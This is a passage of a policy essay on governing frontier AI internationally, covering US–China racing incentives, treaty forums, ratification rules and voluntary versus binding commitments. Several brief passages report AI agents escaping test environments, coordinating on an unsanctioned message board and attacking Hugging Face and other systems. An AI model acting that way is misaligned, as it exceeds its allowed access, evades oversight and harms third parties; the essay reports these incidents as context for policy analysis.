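If China holds back, the United States now gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, with 0 instead of −1. China faces the same payoffs. The dilemma has become a coordination problem in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

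The change comes when racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, that is, when $4 - 20p < 3$, or $p > 5\%$. A government that puts the risk at 2% is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will cheat if it can. The numbers are invented, so the 5% figure isn't meaningful in itself, but any similar set of numbers has such a threshold.

Believing in the danger isn't enough, however. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The example shows how much confidence that takes. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival is holding back. By holding back too, a country gains $20p - 1$ points if the rival does the same and loses 1 point if the rival races. It should therefore hold back when

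$$q(20p - 1) > 1 - q, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1}{20p}.$$

At a 10% risk of losing control, each government must think it at least 50% likely that the other is complying. At a 20% risk the threshold falls to 25%, and at 6% it rises to 83%. The more a government fears losing control, the less it needs reliable inspections. This connects Martin and Kelly's two claims, since good audits can make up for mild fear.

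So far the risk has been the same whether one country races or two. If each racing country instead adds its own 10%, restraint is rational whatever the rival does. If China races, the United States gets $1 - 2 = -1$ by holding back and $2 - 4 = -2$ by joining in. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is strongest under this assumption, which fits a government that mainly fears an accident in its own laboratories. A government that thinks the danger is the same once anybody builds the technology has less reason to stay out of a race that has already begun.

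Other changes to the numbers favour the sceptics. If AI amplifies national power as much as Dodge and Hochberg expect, winning alone might be worth 8 points instead of 4, and the tipping point would rise from 5% to 25%. The two countries also start from unequal positions. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If China values a freeze at only 1.5 points, it prefers to race alone even at a 10% risk, because racing alone still gives it 2 points.

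Salib proposes that the United States threaten throttling to push China towards a mutual deal. In the example, a threat that took one point off China's score for racing would be enough to make restraint the better choice. LawAI points to an inducement that no weapons treaty could offer so easily. A model is computer code, so the United States could give China a copy and still have its own. Sharing would make the freeze more valuable to the country that is behind, but a government that saw AI mainly as a source of power over rivals would be unlikely to agree to share.

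The hardest case may be when the two governments disagree about $p$. If Washington puts the risk at 10% and Beijing at 2%, Beijing will race, and Washington's best reply is to race as well. A conditional treaty could help. Wagman suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs and the enforceable brakes they would trigger. Scholefield's draft is similar in that developers continue until an audit finds an unacceptable risk. The governments would still have to agree on which test results count as a warning, but the less worried government would give up little by signing, because it expects the brakes never to be triggered.

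## Which forum and membership rule would suit a frontier AI treaty?

A frontier AI treaty would probably have the best chance if the United States and China negotiated its core and then opened it to other countries. The two have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty could do little if either stayed out, and they could start one without anyone else's consent. But this plan depends on the American government, and in September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. No choice of forum can remove that obstacle, and rules on who must join and how members treat countries that stay out can only make refusing less attractive.

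### Five possible forums

Governments could negotiate a frontier AI treaty in at least five forums. By early December 2026, they did not appear to have opened treaty talks in any of them.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Progress by early December 2026 | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | It only discusses | One session in July 2026, another due in May 2027 | No mandate to write rules |
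| Negotiation called by the General Assembly | Any UN member | By vote | Speeches and a 22-country declaration | The United States stays away |
| Direct US–China talks | Two | Both must agree | A dialogue, a channel for incidents and undefined "guardrails" | Either leader loses interest |
| Small coalition that opens later | Whoever the founders invite | Founders choose | The same 22-country declaration | Neither leading AI power joins |
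| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Each government signs or declines | Statements without legal force | Each host can change the subject |

The Global Dialogue has the widest membership. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first AI forum to seat every UN member alongside companies, campaigners and researchers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But the General Assembly has mandated only one more session. The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts with a three-year term. Its co-chairs make no policy recommendations because they fear politicising the evidence. The panel collects evidence and the Dialogue discusses it, but neither can draft a treaty.

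The Assembly could create a negotiating body by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. There was some support for this at its September 2026 session. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, was encouraged by the week's events, described in Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump's rejection came the same day. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

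If every country except the United States joined an Assembly treaty, the treaty would cover about 25% of the computing power in those 500 supercomputers. If China stayed out as well, it would cover about 10%. The Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, but the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in the autumn

Direct talks between the United States and China have moved faster than the others, though they started from very little. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had until then resisted saying so publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing. Mark Esposito, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026), saw a shared interest in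 stopping non-state actors from releasing dangerous models, but thought it was unclear whether verifiable treaties would follow.

At the next summit, in Washington in late September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, but some experts valued working groups that could keep problems from escalating.

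The two governments even use different names for their dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's statement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Since the American term now covers AI in general, a headline about a "superintelligence" agreement does not mean the leaders discussed limits on systems smarter than people.

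At the Washington meeting, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two countries disagreed less about the channel itself. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

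Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the CCW review conference. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

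The clearest result was about weapons, and it is still vague. Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Under the first wording, a person would have a part in every drone strike. Under the second, an army could let drones choose and strike one truck after another without a person involved, because no single strike would be a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says in its subheading that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The same is true of most of the autumn's results.

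The two governments can agree quickly because only two leaders have to consent. The leaders were also due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, whereas the CCW parties in Geneva usually meet once a year. But the leaders have so far agreed only on non-binding phrases, which are far less precise than the CCW's September elements.

### Small groups and summits

Small groups tend to reach agreement sooner. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries cut tariffs by 26% after eight months. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay.

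The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space is a better model for AI than the landmine campaign, the usual example of a small group that opens to others later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text in Moscow in less than two weeks that July, opened it to every country in August, and brought it into force in October. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty still mattered from the start because its founders did most of the testing.

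The 22 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration are in the opposite position because the group doesn't include the United States or China, so its members can have at most about a tenth of the computing power between them. They could still usefully draft a text, as Norway and its partners did for cluster munitions, but other governments would have to sign it before it restrained anyone developing frontier AI.

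Both leading powers are also building their own coalitions. By June 2026, the American one, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories and a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. Neither group aims to limit frontier AI. They could make a later treaty harder by sorting countries into rival camps, or easier if the two powers struck a deal and each brought its partners along.

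The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on safety. By 2025 the host had replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and many attendees found the summit more like a trade show, Chesterman writes. The AI100 project, a long-running Stanford study of AI's effects on society, concluded on 10 November 2026 that declarations from such meetings have no legal force or effect on norms. It also criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). A summit could be a good place to sign a finished treaty, but it is a poor place to write one because each host sets a new agenda.

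### Forum shopping

With so many forums, a government can choose the one that suits it, which political scientists call forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues write that a state may move an issue to another body, abandon a body, create a new one, or work in several at once so that they compete. It may do this to gain more influence over the result, or to satisfy critics at home by sending a problem to a body with no power to solve it.

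Forum shopping depends on what the three researchers call fragmentation, where several organisations cover the same subject with different members, scope and rules. Powerful states gain most from forum shopping. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to deal with intellectual property, richer countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the developing countries' protests.

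Cihon and colleagues used the CCW as one of their examples in 2020, when frustrated campaigners were threatening to take autonomous weapons to another forum. They thought this might speed up progress, but might also lead to more forum shopping and to agreements that were weak or that nobody carried out. Six years later, supporters of a treaty have added meetings in Vienna and New York without leaving the CCW talks in Geneva, so they have neither a quick treaty nor a weak one.

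International talks on AI in general have become much more fragmented. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and after the United States vetoed it in the G7, talks on a replacement moved to the OECD. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel. In about six weeks of summer 2026, governments could attend a G7 summit, the Global Dialogue, two other UN-linked AI and internet meetings and China's AI conference. A small foreign ministry can't staff all of these. Cihon and colleagues had warned that scattered meetings shut out poorer states and campaigners.

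They also suggested three ways to judge whether such a patchwork was working: whether the bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. Coordination looks fairly good. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the forums converging on the same risks, partly because they drew on the same scientific reports. The bodies have done poorly at filling gaps. In 2020 no international law clearly covered AI that could outperform people at every task, and governments have still not negotiated one.

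Some companies have also favored certain forums over others. In 2020 the leading developers sent people to the OECD's expert group but seemed to give UN internet meetings less priority. By 2026 their executives were having lunch with G7 leaders and briefing the Security Council. Their involvement gives negotiators better access to technical knowledge and the companies a say in whichever forum hosts the talks.

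### Whose ratification should the treaty need?

A treaty enters into force, and starts to bind its members, once it meets a condition set in its text. The condition may require ratification by a minimum number of states, by states that account for a set share of the activity the treaty limits, or by every country on a list. It therefore determines which holdouts can keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone else.

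The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The rule made sense, because a test ban without India or China would have worried their rivals. But India had already blocked the text in Geneva's Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India could no longer block the text, but as one of the 44 it could still keep the treaty from entering into force. Thirty years later, the treaty still hasn't done so. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India.

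The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for a two-thirds share of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. It entered into force in January 1989, less than sixteen months after it was signed.

A share rule can also give one country the power to block a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. It had to be ratified by countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions. The United States, with 36%, refused to join, and the other countries apart from Russia had only 47% between them, so the treaty needed Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to back its entry into the WTO.

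### Two vetoes or 128

The same arithmetic works for frontier AI. The UN panel's first report, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, gives the United States about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Suppose the treaty needs members with a share $T$ of that total. A state with a share $s$ has a veto if all the others together would fall short:

$$1 - s < T, \quad\text{or}\quad s > 1 - T.$$

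| Share the treaty needs | A state has a veto if it holds | States with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | More than 30% | The United States |
| 90% | More than 10% | The United States and China |
| 99% | More than 1% | The United States, China and at most nine others |
| Every party's agreement, as in the CCW | Anything | 128 |

Under a 99% rule, any state with more than 1% of the total would have a veto. At most nine other states could have that much, because they share only the remaining 10%, so even this strict rule would create no more than eleven vetoes.

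The 70% rule, which looks the most permissive, would be useless because the United States would meet it alone. The treaty could then begin without China, and Washington would have no reason to accept that. To require both countries, the threshold must be above 85%, the combined share of every country except China. It should not exceed 90%, or the treaty would also need a third country. A threshold of about 88% would give only the United States and China a veto, with a little room for error.

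That room could disappear quickly. If American companies built fast enough to push China's share down to 11%, everyone else would have 89%, and China could no longer veto under an 88% threshold. Drafters could prevent this by fixing the shares at a past date, as the Montreal Protocol did with 1986. The measure is also rough because Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad. If the panel counted machines by location, China's 15% understates what its developers can use. Naming the two countries would be simpler, as long as the treaty named no others.

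Cutting the number of vetoes from 128 to two would remove Russia's, but it would not change the odds that the least willing necessary member agrees, and the United States is necessary in every row of the table. A veto over entry into force still does less damage than a veto in the CCW. A government that dislikes the treaty can delay it, but can't remove wording from a text it never intends to join.

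Negotiators may still weaken a text hoping to win over a necessary member. Cihon and colleagues cite the Paris climate agreement, whose drafters settled for national pledges with few legal duties so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States later left anyway. The researchers see a general trade-off between breadth (more members) and depth (stricter rules). For frontier AI, the membership that matters is that of two countries, so drafters could give up many other members before weakening the treaty's limits.

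### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol gave holdouts reasons to join. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay those countries' costs of switching to alternatives. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs.

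A small model shows how the parts fit together. Suppose joining costs a country $c$, losing all trade with members would cost it $b$, and members make up a share $m$ of its market. It should join if

$$b\,m > c.$$

Suppose a country would lose $b = 10$ if it were shut out of its whole market, and joining the treaty would cost it $c = 4$. If its loss from a trade ban is proportional to the members' share of that market, it joins once they make up more than 40%. A payment that covers half the cost of joining lowers this threshold to 20%. A few small countries that started a trade ban on their own would mostly hurt themselves. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until its members accounted for two thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so its trade ban put pressure on outsiders from the start.

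Chips are the obvious thing to withhold from countries outside a frontier AI treaty, but the United States has already used much of this leverage for another purpose. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened China's access to advanced chips again, and the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy is the second-tier H200. The United States can't threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell, but it could offer to sell China more if China accepted limits and inspections.

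Washington's offer may lose value as Chinese chips improve. Bessent said that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own supply, although he thinks it is many years behind.

Other governments have much less leverage if the United States refuses. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, and exclusion from the European market would cost American developers a lot. The Dutch government could also withhold ASML's chip-making machines. But the Netherlands, Germany and the EU all joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and they seem unlikely to threaten the country that leads it. Trade law is another obstacle, since Cihon and colleagues found that fear of breaking WTO rules had kept trade measures out of some environmental treaties.

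Incentives to join would work better with the other 190 or so states. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments would therefore probably accept rules on systems they can't build in return for computing power, training and access to models. Countries could learn to hold out for a better offer, so the founders should publish one set of terms for every country that joins by a certain date.

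### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Chesterman goes further and says that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that governments sometimes act swiftly, as they did on the ozone layer.

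The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial test. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from inside a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

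Governments did respond. Within about two months, the UN panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", the 22 countries made their declaration, the Security Council heard from the companies, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The break-in may have helped produce the incident channel, though Trump and Xi had already found common ground on dangerous models in May.

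None of this limits what anyone may build, and Trump rejected international governance the day after the panel's warning. Believers in the crisis theory can fairly reply that a break-in is much less serious than a world war. But if they dismiss every shock that produces no treaty as too small, no event could count against the theory. Chesterman's examples also include only crises that were followed by an institution. He gives climate change as a counterexample, since scientists broadly agree on the danger and governments still struggle to act. The Zaporizhzhia deaths are another counterexample, since delegates in Geneva weakened their text two months later.

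A crisis seems to help treaty-making most when a draft already exists. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and on the atmospheric test ban soon after that. The test ban followed quickly because diplomats had been discussing one since 1958, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft in August 1962, two months before the crisis. A frightened government with no text to sign may just as easily decide to build faster than its rival. The 22 countries that want AI under human control could write a draft now without Washington's permission, specifying the limits, the two necessary members and the terms for joining.

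## Should frontier AI rules begin as voluntary commitments or binding law?

Governments could reasonably begin with a few binding duties to disclose and accept inspection, alongside voluntary technical standards detailed enough to become law later. AI companies' voluntary promises have been weak largely because each company sets its own limits and judges its own compliance. A badly drafted treaty could have the same faults, so legal force alone is not enough to make a rule work.

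### Three scales instead of one

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces the contrast between hard and soft law with three scales. Obligation is how far a text legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how clearly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give an outside body, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret or enforce the rules or settle disputes.

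A text can rank high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 nuclear test ban is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone except its members. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise, but its signatories expressly stated that it was not legally binding. American antitrust law is binding but vague, and courts have spent more than a century deciding what counts as a "restraint of trade".

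None of the scales measures how much a text requires or whether anyone obeys it. Precision can even make a rule weaker. A driver who normally goes 50 miles an hour may slow down for a "drive slowly" sign but has no reason to slow down for a limit of 55.

Vagueness does more damage in international law than in domestic law. Few international courts can settle what a vague rule means, so the governments it is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Türkiye did this in September 2026, when it said that "must" in the expert group's text referred only to duties a state already had.

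### Five texts compared

These grades follow the indicators that Abbott and colleagues list for each scale. The grades are rough, and another reader could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Low | Low | None |
| CCW mandate, November 2026 | Low | High on the timetable, low on the result | Low |
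| Seoul commitments by AI companies, 2024 | Low | Medium | Low |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | High for states that ratify | Low | Low |
| Treaty capping training (Scher and colleagues' draft) | High | High | Medium |

The guiding principles rank lowest because they create no legal duties of their own, set no standard of human control, and leave each government to decide whether it has complied.

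The November mandate sets when the expert group will meet and report, but does not specify what the instrument must prohibit or whether it will be binding. It places no duty on armies. It involves a little delegation because it gives the group a task, but the group's members are the same governments that would have to follow the rules, and any of them can object.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. These promises are much more definite than anything in the 2019 principles. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and no outside body can rule that a company has exceeded them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable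 risks* notes that 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying such thresholds in a separate statement.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. The convention requires states that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its duties are broad, and each state may choose whether to apply them directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. The convention does not cover national defence. Its members meet and report to one another, but no court enforces it.

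The convention requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on AI that is incompatible with human rights, so a government could decide it needs neither and still comply. The same OECD-hosted essay overstates this requirement when it says the convention "includes a moratorium" on such AI.

The proposed cap on training ranks highest because it sets a specific limit of $10^{24}$ operations and gives inspectors access to data centres. It gets only "medium" for delegation because the United States or China could veto a short-notice inspection of its own sites. It is also the only one of the five that nobody has adopted, and drafters can easily write a proposal that scores well on all three scales when nobody has to sign it.

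### How the companies' promises have fared

The Seoul commitments did get companies to write safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies. Twenty had signed the commitments by then, so a large minority had apparently not done the most basic thing they had promised, which was to write one.

The study scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which it would pause development, though both are central to the Seoul promise.

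A company with a low score may take precautions it does not publish, and a company with a good framework may not follow it. The study is therefore better evidence of how precise the frameworks are than of how safely companies behave. It suggests that companies left themselves plenty of room to interpret their frameworks later.

A company can easily revise a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The usual defence is that a company that stops alone gives up its lead without making the world much safer. This may well be true, but if so, the original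 promise had the same weakness.

Anthropic then slowed down without having promised to. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

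Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the pause's length. Anthropic could still use all six weeks to improve its defences. But a rival government could not base its plans on the pause, because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

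The agreed limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed on the same day would address the problem of one developer having to stop alone. But they would repeat the main weakness of the Seoul commitments unless someone other than the developers decided whether their safeguards were adequate.

A shared promise also carries a legal risk that a unilateral one does not. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

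Public statements in favour of caution seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. But antitrust law is vague until a court applies it, so company lawyers can't be sure in advance which joint commitments are safe. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that required every developer to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

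### What enforceable law adds, and where it stops

The EU's AI Act provides enforcement powers that the Seoul commitments lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

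Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. If a signatory of the Seoul commitments abandoned its framework, critics could complain, but no one had powers like the Commission's to demand its records or fine it.

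The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a developer might avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe or using it only inside the company. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing behind these break-ins, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

That gap could grow if companies stop releasing their frontier models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A law that regulates products is much less effective when the most dangerous model is never sold. An international limit on training would cover that model, which is one of the best reasons to want a treaty as well as regional law.

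### The case for starting with voluntary rules

Voluntary rules are quicker to agree on. The companies settled the Seoul commitments in time for a single summit, whereas the Geneva expert group needed three years to draw up a list of elements. The Seoul signatories included the leading American companies and Chinese ones such as Zhipu (now Z.ai), and no treaty on frontier AI covers both groups.

Lawmakers who move early can also get the rules wrong. Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer crime law that, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. He also cites the opposite mistake, two decades of inaction on social media that left governments struggling to deal with the harm. Rules for any fast-moving technology are easier to impose early, but officials know less about it then. For example, a computing threshold for frontier AI that makes sense this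 year may miss dangerous models within three years.

A voluntary text can also get around a veto. Abbott and colleagues describe how a binding social measure in the European Community would have needed unanimity, so every member except Britain adopted a charter that was deliberately softer than legislation. Those members then used the charter to guide later laws.

The voluntary Seoul frameworks have also begun to become part of enforceable regulation. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines if they don't. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers of the most advanced models for a framework. This change took little more than a year, far faster than the 2019 weapons principles have moved. Unlike the weapons negotiators, California and the EU could legislate without the consent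 of every company or country concerned.

### The case against

Starting with voluntary rules can use up the time in which governments might have agreed on a treaty. Suppose a voluntary agreement gives $v$ units of protection a year from now on, and a treaty would give $b$ units a year but takes $T$ years to conclude. If starting with the voluntary agreement delays the treaty by a further $D$ years, it is worth doing only when

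$$vT > (b-v)D.$$

Starting with voluntary rules is worthwhile only if the protection they provide before a treaty would otherwise arrive exceeds the protection lost by delaying it. Suppose voluntary rules give 2 units of protection a year, a treaty would give 10, and the treaty is four years away. Starting with voluntary rules is then better only if it delays the treaty by less than one year. If the voluntary rules gave 5 units a year, a delay of up to four years would be acceptable.

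Supporters of voluntary rules can reply that $D$ might be negative, because practice with a voluntary text makes a treaty easier to write. They can also argue that if dangerous systems arrive within two years, as the shortest forecasts suggest, a treaty that takes four will be late whether or not voluntary rules come first, so even weak protection is worth having. But this argument works only if the voluntary rules actually protect people, because when $v$ is near zero they don't justify any delay to a treaty.

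False reassurance makes $v$ look larger than it is. A minister can see a dozen published frameworks and conclude that the companies have the risks under control, although most of the frameworks do not specify when development would stop. A treaty can mislead people in the same way. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty legally binds its members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, but this obligation is so general that a breach is hard to prove.

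The remaining objection is that anyone can leave a voluntary arrangement freely. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to drop its pause commitments. Governments have changed their own initiatives just as freely. Chesterman points out that Britain and the United States had both renamed their AI safety institutes within two years of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Binding treaties also allow withdrawal, but they usually make it somewhat harder. Most arms control agreements copy a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Each member judges this for itself, so the clause cannot stop a determined government from leaving, but it does require the government to leave openly.

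Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from the heads of AI companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, so this is not a fringe view among international lawyers. Their September article appeared a week before company leaders asked the Security Council for common testing standards. It is hard to justify leaving limits to the discretion of developers who call their own systems dangerous.

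The choice between voluntary commitments and binding law should depend more on whether companies would gain by breaking a rule than on how urgent the rule is. Urgency is a weaker guide because the quickest agreement to reach is often one that binds nobody. Companies have good reason to follow a common method for reporting test results, since it saves them work and lets customers compare products. But they have a strong reason to break a limit on training if they think a rival will, so the limit needs legal force much more than the reporting method does.

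### Designs between the two

In a framework treaty, states first accept general duties and a procedure for adding stricter ones. The ozone agreements are the usual model. The 1985 Vienna Convention was binding but mostly urged its members to cooperate. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise limits on specific chemicals. The OECD-hosted essay suggests that an agreement on AI red lines could also be a framework convention.

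For frontier AI, the framework might require members to declare large chip clusters, report serious incidents and admit inspectors. A first protocol could then cap training. The two leading powers could accept the framework before agreeing on the size of the cap, and the declarations would give them better information for setting it.

But the CCW is a framework treaty too, and its members have not added a protocol since 2003. One objection can stop a new protocol. Under the Montreal Protocol, if consensus fails, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty with a two-thirds vote that binds all of them. Anyone copying the ozone design should copy this voting rule as well, although the United States and China would probably insist on keeping a veto over any change to the cap.

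The CCW's rule that new members must accept at least two protocols is worth borrowing because it keeps them from joining the general part alone. An AI framework could similarly require each new member to accept the first protocol, which would prevent governments from joining only to look cooperative.

The alternative is to write precise technical standards before giving them legal force. Officials and engineers would agree on how to count training operations, what an auditor must see and which events qualify as AI incidents. The United States and China could start by defining an incident, since they have a channel for reporting incidents but have not publicly said what one is. The independent audits that Martin and Kelly envisage would need standards like these whether the rules were in a treaty or a voluntary commitment.

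The World Bank writes detailed policies on subjects such as environmental assessment, which become legally binding when the bank puts them into a loan agreement. A government could do the same with an AI standard, without waiting for a treaty, by making it a condition of a chip export licence or a public contract.

The EU's code of practice combines the two approaches. The AI Act imposes broad legal duties, and the code gives companies a detailed but optional way to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act. A company that declines to sign the Seoul commitments, by contrast, has no obligations under them.

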